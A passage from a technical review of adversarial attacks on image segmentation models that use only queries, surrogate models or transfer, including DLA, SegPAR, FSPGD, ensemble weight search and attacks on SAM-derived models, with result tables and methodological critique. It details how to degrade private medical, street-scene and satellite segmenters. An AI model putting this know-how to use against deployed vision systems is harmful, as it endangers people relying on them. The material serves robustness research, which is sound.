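Chen and colleagues built the Discrete Linear Attack (DLA) from these findings. It has two phases, and the first uses a fifth of the queries. In this phase, DLA covers the clean image with stripes one pixel wide, horizontal and vertical on alternate queries, and shifts all the pixels in each stripe by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, chosen at random. Each query tries a new pattern, and DLA keeps the one that gives the lowest mIoU.

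In the second phase it flips signs in that pattern. It first flips the whole pattern, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to single stripes, keeping a flip whenever the image's mIoU falls. The blocks are bands that run the full length of the stripes. Here is an invented run with four vertical stripes, starting from an mIoU of 30%:

| Flip | Pattern tried | mIoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
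| All four | − + − − | 34% | reject |
| Left half | − + + + | 27% | keep |
| Right half | − + − − | 34% | reject |
| Stripe 1 | + + + + | 31% | reject |
| Stripe 2 | − − + + | 22% | keep |
| Stripe 3 | − − − + | 25% | reject |
| Stripe 4 | − − + − | 24% | reject |

On a real image the attack never gets that far in 50 queries. The first 10 queries are for stripes. The next 31 cover the flips of the whole, the halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, and the last 9 cover only 9 of the 32 next smaller bands. In an image 1,024 pixels high with horizontal stripes, each of those bands is still 32 rows deep.

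An attacker can save the perturbed image as an ordinary lossless file, since DLA changes colour values by whole numbers.

### Eight attacks at 50 and 200 queries

Chen and colleagues tested five models on 150 validation images from Cityscapes and 250 from ADE20K, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Three of the models (FCN, PSPNet and DeepLabv3) are convolutional, while SegFormer and MaskFormer use transformers. They compared their attack with Random Attack and six score-based attacks from image classification. They justify using the score-based attacks by noting that mIoU is a continuous number computed from labels, so it can stand in for a score.

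The table gives the mIoU left after 50 and 200 queries, averaged over three runs, for two of the models.

| Attack | PSPNet, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes | PSPNet, ADE20K | SegFormer, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.83% | 80.43% | 37.68% | 43.74% |
| Random Attack | 48.81 / 47.18 | 58.59 / 56.07 | 27.72 / 27.36 | 38.02 / 37.64 |
| NES | 48.34 / 47.40 | 58.00 / 55.34 | 26.57 / 26.26 | 36.35 / 36.06 |
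| Square Attack | 48.47 / 49.18 | 56.71 / 52.18 | 26.87 / 25.89 | 35.43 / 34.76 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 46.69 / 45.80 | 55.67 / 54.81 | 26.82 / 26.47 | 35.22 / 32.18 |
| SimBA | 46.27 / 40.22 | 54.17 / 52.67 | 26.36 / 22.92 | 36.70 / 34.81 |
| SignHunter | 33.52 / 26.04 | 41.38 / 34.18 | 24.21 / 20.16 | 32.56 / 28.22 |
| Bandits | 20.81 / 17.55 | 39.43 / 36.14 | 25.02 / 23.93 | 36.32 / 35.03 |
| DLA | 2.14 / 2.06 | 18.12 / 17.78 | 10.19 / 9.85 | 28.91 / 27.85 |

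DLA outperforms the other attacks in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, but on SegFormer with ADE20K, SignHunter comes within 0.4 points of it at 200 queries. SegFormer is the hardest of the five models to damage, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to its self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate distant parts of an image. MaskFormer, which they tested with a convolutional backbone, fell to 2.79% on Cityscapes.

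The query budgets are very small for most of the rival attacks. NES used 10 queries per gradient estimate, so it took only five steps in the 50-query test and 20 in the 200-query test. SignHunter was still improving quickly, going from 47.05% at 50 queries to 27.06% at 200 on MaskFormer for Cityscapes, while DLA had almost stopped improving by then. The comparison therefore shows which attack is fastest, but not which would be strongest after 10,000 queries.

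DLA has most of its effect within the first few queries. With 10 queries, it reduced SegFormer's score on Cityscapes to 18.89%, less than a point above its score with 50. Two of the 10 queries tried stripe patterns, and the other eight flipped large bands. In a separate test with 200 queries, sign flips in the second phase improved on random updates by only 0.76 points. The attack seems to exploit a vulnerability to stripes in general, and the search adds little.

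It is therefore puzzling that Square Attack did no better than random noise on PSPNet for Cityscapes, since the attack described in *Square Attack* also starts from vertical stripes of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. Its squares shrink proportionally sooner in a shorter run. Over 50 steps, with first squares set to 5% of the image as in this test, all the squares together would cover at most about 7% of it, so the perturbation would still consist almost entirely of the starting stripes.

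Square Attack draws a separate sign for each colour channel, while DLA uses one sign for all three. When the signs differ, the channels' effects on brightness partly cancel, so Square Attack changes brightness half as much on average. This difference may not be enough to explain a gap between 48.47% and 2.14%. Chen and colleagues give the size of the first square but do not mention the stripes, so their version may have left them out. An evaluator should rerun Square Attack with its stripes before concluding that it is useless on segmentation.

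The random baseline's result is also odd, because PSPNet lost 29 points of mIoU even though the 50 random steps typically add up to a change of about two brightness levels out of 255 at this budget.

### Does the attacker need the true labels?

DLA needs the image's mIoU after every query, which has to be computed against a reference map. Chen and colleagues write the attacker's objective in terms of the image's labels $y$, which suggests that they used the true map, but they don't explicitly say so. A customer of a segmentation service has no true map and would have to draw one by hand.

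As in a score-based attack, the model's prediction on the clean image, obtained with one query, can replace the ground-truth label map. This causes mistakes only at pixels that the model already misclassifies. If the model labels part of a car as road, changing that label to car counts as a success even though it corrects an error. On Cityscapes, where the clean mIoUs are between 74% and 80%, the substitution probably makes little difference. It could matter more on ADE20K, where they are between 34% and 46%.

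### SegPAR: few pixels, any colour

Unlike DLA, which changes every pixel slightly, a sparse attack changes a small number of pixels by any amount. *SegPAR*, published in August 2026, compares these changes to hot or dead pixels in a camera sensor and to stickers on road signs. Its attack sets each colour channel of a chosen pixel to 0 or 255, which leaves eight possible colours, including black and white.

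The attack adapts RFPAR, an earlier attack that uses reinforcement learning. In RFPAR, a small network (the agent) looks at the whole image and proposes pixels to change. It receives a reward according to the effect on the target's output and gradually learns to propose better ones. On a segmentation model, such an agent tends to spend its queries on a few large or easily damaged regions. SegPAR therefore searches class by class:

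1. It queries the model on the clean image and splits the predicted map into one region per class. These regions stay fixed for the rest of the attack.
2. For each class, the agent sees only the rectangle that encloses the region. It assigns every pixel in the rectangle a probability of selection and sets that probability to zero outside the region, so the rectangle around a pedestrian does not lead to changes in the road behind.
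3. The agent samples pixels and colours, and the attack queries the model on the altered image.
4. Each class gets its own reward, computed only from the labels inside its region, and the agent learns from these rewards.
5. When the rewards stop improving, the attack keeps the best image so far, resets the agent and continues from that image.

Unlike DLA, SegPAR does not use the true labels during the attack. It compares each new label map with the model's prediction on the clean image, and uses the true labels only to evaluate the final image.

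### Four things that can happen to a pixel

Because SegPAR accumulates altered pixels over many steps, it also has to handle pixels whose labels revert. RFPAR's reward counts every pixel whose label changes between the current image and the new candidate. SegPAR uses a discrepancy reward instead. For a pixel that the model labels road on the clean image, the table shows the contribution to each reward in the four possible cases.

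| Case | Before the step | After the step | Standard reward | Discrepancy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays wrong | car | car | 0 | 0 |
| Reverts | car | road | +1 | −1 |
| Becomes wrong | road | car | +1 | +1 |
| Swaps one error for another | car | sky | +1 | 0 |

Suppose one candidate image makes 30 pixels newly wrong, corrects 50 and moves 20 from one wrong class to another. A second makes 40 pixels newly wrong and changes nothing else. The standard reward is 100 for the first and 40 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer an image that corrects more pixels than it makes wrong. The discrepancy reward is −20 for the first and 40 for the second.

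In symbols, let $d_{ij}$ be 1 if the current label at a pixel differs from the clean prediction and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat d_{ij}$ be the same for the candidate. With $M^k_{ij}$ equal to 1 inside the region of class $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and $n$ the number of pixels that the agent alters in that region, the reward for the class is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} M^k_{ij}\,(\hat d_{ij} - d_{ij})$$

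DLA does not have this problem, because it measures every candidate against the same reference map. Pixels still revert during DLA, but a reversion always counts against the candidate that caused it.

### Results at 1,000 queries

*SegPAR* compares the attack with three others on 100 validation images per dataset, allowing 1,000 queries per image and aiming to change at most 5% of the pixels. PointWise and SparseEvo follow the boundary approach, starting from a heavily altered image and restoring pixels as long as the attack still counts as a success. They therefore need a threshold for the share of changed labels. *SegPAR* tries several thresholds and uses the run in which the share of changed pixels is closest to 5%.

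| Model and dataset | Clean mIoU | SparseEvo | RFPAR | SegPAR | Pixels SegPAR changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.793 | 0.246 | 0.153 | 0.057 | 3.53% |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 0.802 | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 3.96% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 0.780 | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.481 | 3.89% |
| PSPNet, ADE20K | 0.380 | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.087 | 3.11% |
| PSPNet, Pascal VOC | 0.860 | 0.488 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 2.29% |

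SegPAR produced the lowest mIoU in every test and changed fewer pixels than the other attacks. The two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, were the most robust, as SegFormer was against DLA. Sparse changes can still be visible, since 3.53% of a full-resolution Cityscapes image is about 74,000 pixels, all in pure black, white or saturated colour.

SegPAR's lead could come from its discrepancy reward or from searching by class, and a further experiment helps to separate the two by adding the reward to three older sparse attacks that search the whole image. On Pascal VOC the reward made a large difference. Against PSPNet, an attack called Pixle went from 0.374 to 0.246, almost level with SegPAR, although it changed twice as many pixels. On Cityscapes the best older attack with the new reward left PSPNet at 0.139, compared with 0.057 for SegPAR, and RFPAR did worse with the new reward than with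 the old one. The proposed reason is that in a large image few candidates increase the number of wrong pixels, so the agent rarely gets a positive reward. Searching by class seems to matter most for large street scenes, and the reward for Pascal VOC.

A comparison by class, in which SegPAR and RFPAR both used the standard reward, supports the same conclusion. SegPAR lowered the IoUs of small but important classes much earlier than RFPAR did, with sharp drops for traffic signs, traffic lights, people and riders within about 200 queries.

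### Adversarially trained models

SegPAR is one of the few label-only attacks with published results on defended segmentation models. The defences are DDC-AT, which Song and colleagues say treats pixels differently depending on their boundary properties, and SAT, a simpler form of adversarial training. The table gives the mIoU before and after the attack.

| Model | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
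| PSPNet, undefended | 0.793 → 0.057 | 0.860 → 0.240 |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 0.714 → 0.405 | 0.835 → 0.382 |
| PSPNet, SAT | 0.677 → 0.384 | 0.891 → 0.332 |
| DeepLabv3, undefended | 0.798 → 0.101 | 0.861 → 0.238 |
| DeepLabv3, DDC-AT | 0.710 → 0.428 | 0.828 → 0.297 |
| DeepLabv3, SAT | 0.693 → 0.394 | 0.775 → 0.326 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal on Cityscapes but only a little on Pascal VOC. *SegPAR* conjectures that this is partly because Cityscapes images are larger, so a sparse attack has more pixels to search. Size alone cannot be the reason, since the undefended PSPNet's score collapsed on the same images with the same number of queries. The clean score of 0.891 for PSPNet with SAT on Pascal VOC also looks strange, because it is higher than the undefended model's and adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy.

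### Against white-box sparse attacks

SegPAR often beat PGD₀, a version of PGD for sparse perturbations, even though SegPAR uses only predicted labels and an attack that uses gradients should do better. It also came close to the stronger sPGD, which uses gradients too and optimises the positions of the altered pixels separately from their values.

The comparison put the white-box attacks at a disadvantage. It treats one query as equal to one gradient step and allows 1,000 of either per image. SegPAR used its queries in a single run that altered more and more pixels. The white-box attacks divided their 1,000 steps among five sparsity levels, with 200 for each, and PGD₀ split each 200 into 20 restarts of 10 steps. The white-box attacks also all maximised plain cross-entropy, which puts most of its weight on pixels that are already misclassified.

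Gradient masking could also produce this result, but weak white-box attacks are a more likely explanation. *SegPAR* concludes that segmentation needs stronger white-box sparse attacks.

### Why SegPAR and SEA cannot be ranked

After SegPAR, the PSPNet trained with DDC-AT had an mIoU of 0.382 on Pascal VOC. SEA reduced DDC-AT's pixel accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255. The two attacks may change the image differently, so these results don't establish that SEA is the stronger attack or that DDC-AT withstands label-only attackers.

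SEA limits how much each pixel can change (an $\ell_\infty$ budget), which *FSPGD* (2025) describes as common practice for segmentation, while SegPAR limits only how many pixels change. SegPAR therefore allows raising one pixel from 100 to 255 but not raising every pixel by 1, and SEA allows the reverse. A model can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to the other.

Converting both budgets to a common distance does not make the attacks directly comparable. In a 500 × 375 photograph with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 23.5. Changing 2.55% of the pixels, the share that SegPAR altered on this model, from mid-grey to extreme colours gives about 60. By that measure SegPAR had the larger budget and did less damage, but it also had no access to gradients and confined its changes to that 2.55% of the pixels.

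DLA follows the same rule as SEA, at the same budget of 8. An evaluator could run it on DDC-AT or PIR-AT and compare the label-only results with SEA's, image by image, to check for gradient masking. Chen and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained model in their comparison of the eight attacks.

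## Attacking through surrogate models

A pure transfer attack is computed on a surrogate model without any access to the target, whereas query-only attacks such as DLA need the target's output after every attempt. Transfer attacks can also expose gradient masking, as perturbations computed on FCN8s did for CRF-RNN.

### Why perturbations weaken on the way

Suppose an attacker may change two grey pixels by $a$ and $b$, each by at most 4 in either direction. The surrogate's loss rises by $4a-3b$ and the target's by $2a+3b$. The best attack on the surrogate is $(4,-4)$, which raises its loss by 28. The same attack changes the target's loss by $8-12=-4$, so it slightly improves the target's predictions. Increasing the first pixel raises both losses, but decreasing the second raises the surrogate's loss and lowers the target's.

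Real attacks show the same problem. *FSPGD* compares attacks computed on a PSPNet for Pascal VOC with a ResNet-50 backbone (a 50-layer convolutional network) and tested on models with other backbones. All the attacks used a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. The table gives the mIoU after each attack.

| Attack | Surrogate itself | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | FCN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
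| None | 80.2% | 78.4% | 82.9% | 59.8% |
| RP-PGD | 0.4% | 63.8% | 70.0% | 46.9% |
| CosPGD | 1.8% | 56.6% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| SegPGD | 5.4% | 54.1% | 59.0% | 45.4% |
| PGD | 7.7% | 54.7% | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| DI-FGSM | 6.4% | 32.0% | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| FSPGD | 3.4% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 19.8% |

RP-PGD and CosPGD did the most damage to the surrogate and the least to the targets. They seem to exploit details of the surrogate that other networks lack, so white-box results are a poor guide to choosing a loss for a transfer attack. DI-FGSM, which comes from image classification, randomly resizes the image at each step, making it harder for the attack to rely on these details. The resizing alone accounts for much of the improvement over PGD.

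### Attacking features instead of outputs

FSPGD attacks the feature vectors that the surrogate computes at each location in a middle layer, rather than its predictions. The reasoning is that segmentation networks give separate objects of the same class very similar features, so an attack on the outputs repeats much the same perturbation on every car in a street. This lack of variety makes the attack less likely to work on another network.

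The attack has two losses. The external loss compares the features of the clean image, $f_x$, with those of the attacked image, $f_a$, at the same location $i$:

$$L_{ex} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_x(i),\,f_a(i)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of locations. Maximising the loss turns each feature vector away from its clean direction. The internal loss compares pairs of locations within the attacked image, but only pairs that were similar in the clean one:

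$$L_{in} = -\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{p,q} M(p,q)\,\cos\big(f_a(p),\,f_a(q)\big)$$

The mask $M(p,q)$ is 1 if the clean features at two different locations $p$ and $q$ have a cosine similarity above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the number of pairs with a mask of 1. If two cars have clean features $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, their similarity is 0.8, so the attack tries to make their features less similar. A patch of road with features $(0,1)$ has a similarity of 0 with the first car, so the attack ignores that pair.

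At step $t$ of $T$, FSPGD maximises $\frac{t}{T}L_{ex} + (1-\frac{t}{T})L_{in}$ with ordinary PGD updates. The weight therefore shifts from the internal loss, which makes similar objects look different from each other, to the external loss, which pushes all the features away from the clean ones. This shift matters because the internal loss was weak alone, and a fixed equal mixture did no better than the external loss alone. Middle layers worked best, since early layers mostly capture texture and late ones are too specific to the surrogate.

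On Cityscapes, the experiments also include two transformers, SegFormer and Mask2Former. NI-FGSM in this table also comes from classification and adds momentum to the updates.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean mIoU | PGD | NI-FGSM | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 65.7% | 18.8% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | SegFormer | 60.6% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 41.3% |
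| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | Mask2Former | 68.2% | 59.7% | 50.1% | 47.3% |
| SegFormer | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 29.9% | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| SegFormer | Mask2Former | 68.2% | 48.4% | 43.8% | 39.9% |

In these figures, *FSPGD* leads NI-FGSM by 10 points on the convolutional target but by only about 3 on the two transformers. The paper, however, describes its gains as most pronounced when the surrogate is convolutional and the target is a transformer.

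Attacks also transfer well from SegFormer to PSPNet but poorly in the other direction. This may be because transformers are generally harder to damage, as SegFormer was for DLA and SegPAR. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would probably do better with a transformer surrogate, which is slightly less effective than a convolutional one against convolutional targets but somewhat more effective against other transformers.

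### Several surrogates and a few queries

A perturbation that fools several models has to rely more on what they share. In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker adds a second surrogate whose loss rises by $2a+2b$. With equal weights, the total is $6a-b$ and the best attack is still $(4,-4)$, which fails on the target. If the attacker doubles the second surrogate's weight, the total becomes $8a+b$ and the best attack becomes $(4,4)$, which raises the target's loss by 20. The attacker can't compute the right weights without knowing the target, but could query it to find out which of the two images does more damage.

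Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, turned this idea into an attack on segmentation models and object detectors. It proceeds as follows:

1. **Balance the surrogates.** The attacker computes the loss $L_i$ of each of the $N$ surrogates on the image and sets its weight to $\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_j L_j}{N L_i}$. With losses of 6 and 2, the weights are 2/3 and 2, so both surrogates contribute 4.
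2. **Compute a perturbation.** The attacker runs PGD on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses.
3. **Query the target** with the resulting image and measure the target's loss.
4. **Adjust one weight.** The attacker raises or lowers the weight of one surrogate by a fixed step, recomputes the perturbation and queries again, keeping the value that works best on the target. Then the next surrogate has its turn.

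Balancing the surrogates matters little for segmentation, because they all use cross-entropy and have similar losses. Among object detectors, the loss of one surrogate was nearly 60 times that of another, so balancing matters a great deal.

The attack needs few queries because it searches over a handful of weights instead of every input value in the image. It requires more computation on the attacker's own computer, since every query needs a new PGD run on all the surrogates. With five surrogates, this took about 5.5 seconds per query on one graphics card. As described, the attack needs the target's scores to compute its loss, although an attacker who sees only labels could presumably count wrong pixels instead.

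Cai and colleagues allowed a budget of 8/255 and up to 20 queries. Their targets were PSPNet and DeepLabv3, each with a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 backbone. The six surrogates were other architectures, all with ResNet-50. These are the mIoUs on Cityscapes:

| Attack | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.92% | 78.28% | 79.12% | 77.12% |
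| PGD on PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 3.43% (white-box) | 24.18% | 5.05% | 25.74% |
| Six surrogates, no queries | 3.62% | 4.91% | 4.02% | 4.84% |
| Six surrogates, 20 queries | 0.90% | 1.55% | 0.94% | 1.09% |

The extra surrogates account for most of the improvement on the ResNet-101 targets, before the attacker makes any queries. The full attack even damaged the first target more than white-box PGD did, which again shows how weak plain PGD is. However, undefended models on Cityscapes are an easy test. DLA, which used only label maps and no surrogates, reduced another PSPNet to 2.14% after 50 queries.

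Queries matter more in a targeted attack. Cai and colleagues took the class that covered the most area, such as road, and tried to change the whole region to a class that the model considered very unlikely there. With five surrogates and no queries, they succeeded on 52% of the region's pixels for the two ResNet-50 targets and on 16% and 24% for the ResNet-101 targets. Twenty queries raised the success rates to between 69% and 93%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 69–95%, but no result in its main table is above 92.91%.)

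Perturbations computed only on segmentation models almost never fooled an object detector. When the ensemble contained two detectors and two segmentation models, a single perturbation with a budget of 10/255 succeeded on 60–70% of attempts against both an unseen detector and an unseen segmentation model.

### How far a shared backbone helps

In the Cityscapes table, PGD attacks on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone transferred almost perfectly to DeepLabv3 with the same backbone but much less well to PSPNet with ResNet-101, so sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing the rest of the architecture.

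The supplement to *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* tests this directly on Pascal VOC by attacking the two ResNet-101 targets with two sets of surrogates that differ only in their backbone. The table shows the mIoU of PSPNet; the results for DeepLabv3 were nearly the same.

| Surrogates | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| One, no queries | 38.5% | 24.8% |
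| Six, no queries | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| Six, 20 queries | 18.1% | 4.0% |

One surrogate with the same backbone as the target did as much damage as six built on a different one. An attacker who doesn't know the target's backbone would do better to vary the backbones in the ensemble than to collect six architectures that share one. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are also similar to each other. Against targets with less similar backbones, MobileNetV2 and ResNeSt, an attack using five ResNet-50 surrogates and 20 queries changed only 30–60% of pixels to the chosen class.

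The effect of shared training data is harder to judge. In both *FSPGD* and the tests by Cai and colleagues, the surrogates and targets were trained for the same benchmark, with the same list of classes. A real attacker may have neither the data nor the list, so these results probably overstate how well the attacks would work in practice. Attacks on models derived from Segment Anything (SAM) are closer to that situation.

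### Attacking the descendants of SAM

SAM has a large image encoder that turns the picture into features, a small prompt encoder that processes the user's clicks or boxes, and a small decoder that combines their outputs into a mask. Meta published the weights, and developers adapt the model to other tasks by fine-tuning the image encoder and training a new decoder. A hospital that does this can keep its scans and finished model private, but an attacker can still download the original encoder.

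Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, attack such private models through the public encoder. Their attacker has the image to be altered but knows nothing about the fine-tuned model's task or training data. Since the decoder is new, the attacker tries to change the encoder's features as much as possible and expects this to make the rest of the model fail.

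Fine-tuning makes surrogate attacks harder because it changes the gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient through a network is the product of its layers' derivatives. If two layers have derivatives of 2 and 3, the gradient is 6. If fine-tuning changes the 3 to −1, the gradient becomes −2, and an attack that follows the public model's gradient pushes the pixel in the wrong direction.

The attack, UMI-GRAT, has an offline stage and a stage for each image. The offline stage searches for a single perturbation that disturbs the encoder on most images, since such a general weakness may survive fine-tuning. It uses 20,000 images, half from SAM's training set, SA-1B, and half from ImageNet. The algorithm keeps two copies of the perturbation. It updates one with five gradient steps that push an image's features away from their clean values, and gives the other the smallest extra change that moves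 the features past a fixed threshold. It then replaces the perturbation with the average of the two copies and repeats the process for seven rounds.

For each image to be attacked, the attacker starts from this perturbation and does the following:

1. One FGSM step makes the image's average features more like those of natural photographs, where the public encoder is most at home. (The printed algorithm adds the sign of the gradient, which would increase the difference. Anyone reimplementing it should check whether to subtract.)
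2. Ten further steps push the features away from their clean values, with random noise that stands in for the unknown effects of fine-tuning.

If $d_i$ is the difference between the attacked and clean outputs of the encoder's $i$-th module, and $m$ is the number of modules, the loss in the second step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GR} = \Big\|\, d_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\, d_i \Big\|$$

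Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number from a normal distribution. Without the sum, the attack would only maximise the change in the final features. The sum makes the gradient slightly different each time, so the attack has to find a direction that works for many gradients.

Xia and colleagues used a budget of 10/255. Their clearest result is on a model that outlines organs in abdominal CT scans. Their attack lowered the model's Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas, from 81.9% to 5.2%. MI-FGSM, a standard transfer attack with momentum, lowered it to 40.8%, and the best of the other attacks they tried lowered it to 25.7%. Most of the improvement over MI-FGSM came from the noise. Adding it to MI-FGSM lowered the score to 6.3%, while adding only the universal starting point lowered it to 37.5%.

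UMI-GRAT was barely better than MI-FGSM against models that find camouflaged animals, and an older attack outperformed it on one of the three datasets. These pictures resemble SAM's training data, so the public encoder's gradients already worked well for attacking these models. UMI-GRAT seems most useful when the downstream images are unlike ordinary photographs.

The medical model keeps SAM's original weights and adds small trainable corrections, and the others add small extra layers, so all of them remain close to the surrogate. Transfer between the three sizes of the public SAM was less reliable. UMI-GRAT perturbations computed on the smallest encoder lowered the largest model's mIoU to 15.4%, compared with 35.0% for MI-FGSM. But with the medium encoder as the surrogate, UMI-GRAT did slightly worse than MI-FGSM.

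### A region of adversarial images

In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to find a region of images that disturb the encoder, since a single image may work only because of some peculiarity of the public weights. Their attack, VeSCA, builds the region from simplices. A simplex contains all the weighted averages of its corner points, so three corners give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. If every corner is within the perturbation budget, so is every point in between.

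VeSCA adds corners one at a time. It searches for positions where random points in the simplex strongly change the encoder's features, and it also favors a larger volume to keep the corners from collapsing into one spot. The attack uses four simplices with four corners each and takes a random point from them as its adversarial image. The first corner is also optimized to bring the image's features closer to the average for 40 pictures from SA-1B. This step replaces the compute-heavy offline stage of UMI-GRAT.

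Qin and colleagues compared the two attacks at 10/255 on targets that include the original SAM encoder and one with all its weights fine-tuned.

| Target and measure | Clean | MI-FGSM | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow detection, balanced error rate | 1.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Road networks in satellite images (SAM-Road), recall | 67.9% | 34.1% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Objects named in text (Grounded SAM), average precision | 51.3% | 42.1% | 32.8% | 28.9% |

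The advertised "12.7%" improvement is relative, and corresponds to about three points of recall on SAM-Road. VeSCA also uses far more computation per image than UMI-GRAT, which may explain some of its lead. It optimises about 13 corners with ten updates each, while UMI-GRAT makes ten updates after its starting step. The shadow detector holds up fairly well under both attacks, compared with the 50% balanced error rate of a model that found no shadows.

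In their experiments, moving the features of the shadow images towards those of SA-1B almost doubled the error rate, from 6.0% to 11.5%. An attacker who lacks the target's training data can apparently compensate by moving the image's features towards those of the surrogate's training data.

### One perturbation for every image and prompt

*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) goes further and computes a single perturbation for all images. The attacker needs SAM's weights and 100 images, which can be unrelated to the ones users will submit. For each image, the attack gives SAM ten random prompts and merges the resulting masks into one outline of the main objects. It then adjusts the perturbation so that SAM treats the objects as background and vice versa, and so that the perturbation distorts fine texture but not broad shapes.

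With a budget of 10/255 and single clicks as prompts, a perturbation made from ADE20K images lowered SAM's mIoU on other ADE20K images from 65.4% to 0.4%. One made from Cityscapes street scenes lowered mIoU to 10.5% on ADE20K and 22.2% on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The attack's effectiveness therefore depends somewhat on the images used to make the perturbation.

None of these three attacks requires the attacker to know the exact prompt. UMI-GRAT and VeSCA don't need it because they attack the image encoder, which doesn't take the prompt as input. DarkSAM attacks the final masks, so it has to generalise across prompts, and it does so less evenly. A perturbation made with boxes worked almost as well on clicks as one made with clicks, but perturbations made with clicks transferred less well to boxes. On ADE20K, a perturbation made with clicks lowered the mIoU for box prompts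 by 47 points, compared with 70 for one made with boxes.

Zhou and colleagues call their setting "quasi-black-box", but when the target is the public SAM, the attacker has the target's own weights and lacks only the image and the prompt. They test transfer only on HQ-SAM and PerSAM, two variants that reuse SAM's weights, and the perturbations worked well there too. UMI-GRAT and VeSCA provide better evidence about private models with a different task.

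Research has since moved to SAM's successors. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) presents a universal attack that works across prompts on SAM 2, which also segments video. For SAM 3, which can find every instance of something described in words, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) first tested three attacks designed for the earlier versions. The results led to a new attack that targets how SAM 3 processes images, which suggests that the old ones were not strong enough. The new attack trains on clicks, boxes and text together, and focuses on the prompt of each type that is hardest to defeat.

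Attacks seem to transfer more easily between minor versions of a model. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) trained a perturbation on SAM 3 and applied it unchanged to SAM 3.1, where it also reduced mask quality. The two versions share an interface and have a similar way of deciding whether the requested object is present. Updating a deployed model to the next minor version may therefore give little protection against existing perturbations.

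### Choosing a surrogate for a robust target

Transfer attacks look much weaker against adversarially trained targets. *FSPGD* attacked four models trained with DDC-AT at 8/255 and lowered their mIoU by only 2 to 11 points. SEA reduced the pixel accuracy of a DDC-AT model to 0.0% at the same budget, so testing with transfer attacks alone can make DDC-AT seem far more robust than it is. The surrogates in *FSPGD* were apparently ordinary models, and a robust surrogate might have done better.

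The best evidence comes from image classifiers. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, using either ordinary or adversarially trained surrogates. In the table, GHOST is a transfer attack with one surrogate, and BASES is an earlier version of the weight search by Cai and colleagues, without the balancing step. The figures are attack success rates, the share of images whose predicted label changed.

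| Target | Attack | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50, undefended | BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | GHOST | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | BASES | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Across all the attacks, robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points against robust targets and lowered it by about 35 against the undefended one. An attacker who knows whether the target has had adversarial training can therefore choose the better kind of surrogate. Against Swin-L, Square Attack succeeded on 8.7% of images without any surrogate. The two transfer attacks, GHOST and BASES, did much worse with ordinary surrogates, but with robust ones GHOST came close to that rate and BASES exceeded it.

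Part of the gain for BASES may come from other similarities between the surrogates and the target. The robust surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller model with the same architecture as the target and the same kind of adversarial training. BASES still succeeded much less often than AutoAttack, which succeeded on 26% of images.

Djilani and colleagues also tested a defence that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It ranked second of nine against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the ordinary classifier causes this weakness, because it resembles the attackers' surrogates, which are also ordinary classifiers.

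If the pattern holds for segmentation, the right surrogate for DDC-AT is probably another DDC-AT model with a different backbone. A PIR-AT model might be too robust to be a good match, since DDC-AT's accuracy collapses at budgets far too small to have much effect on PIR-AT. An evaluator who has the training code can build a DDC-AT surrogate and run FSPGD on it. An outside attacker who does not know how the target was trained could compute one adversarial image with each kind of surrogate and use two queries to find out which works better.

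## Adapting the attack to the defence

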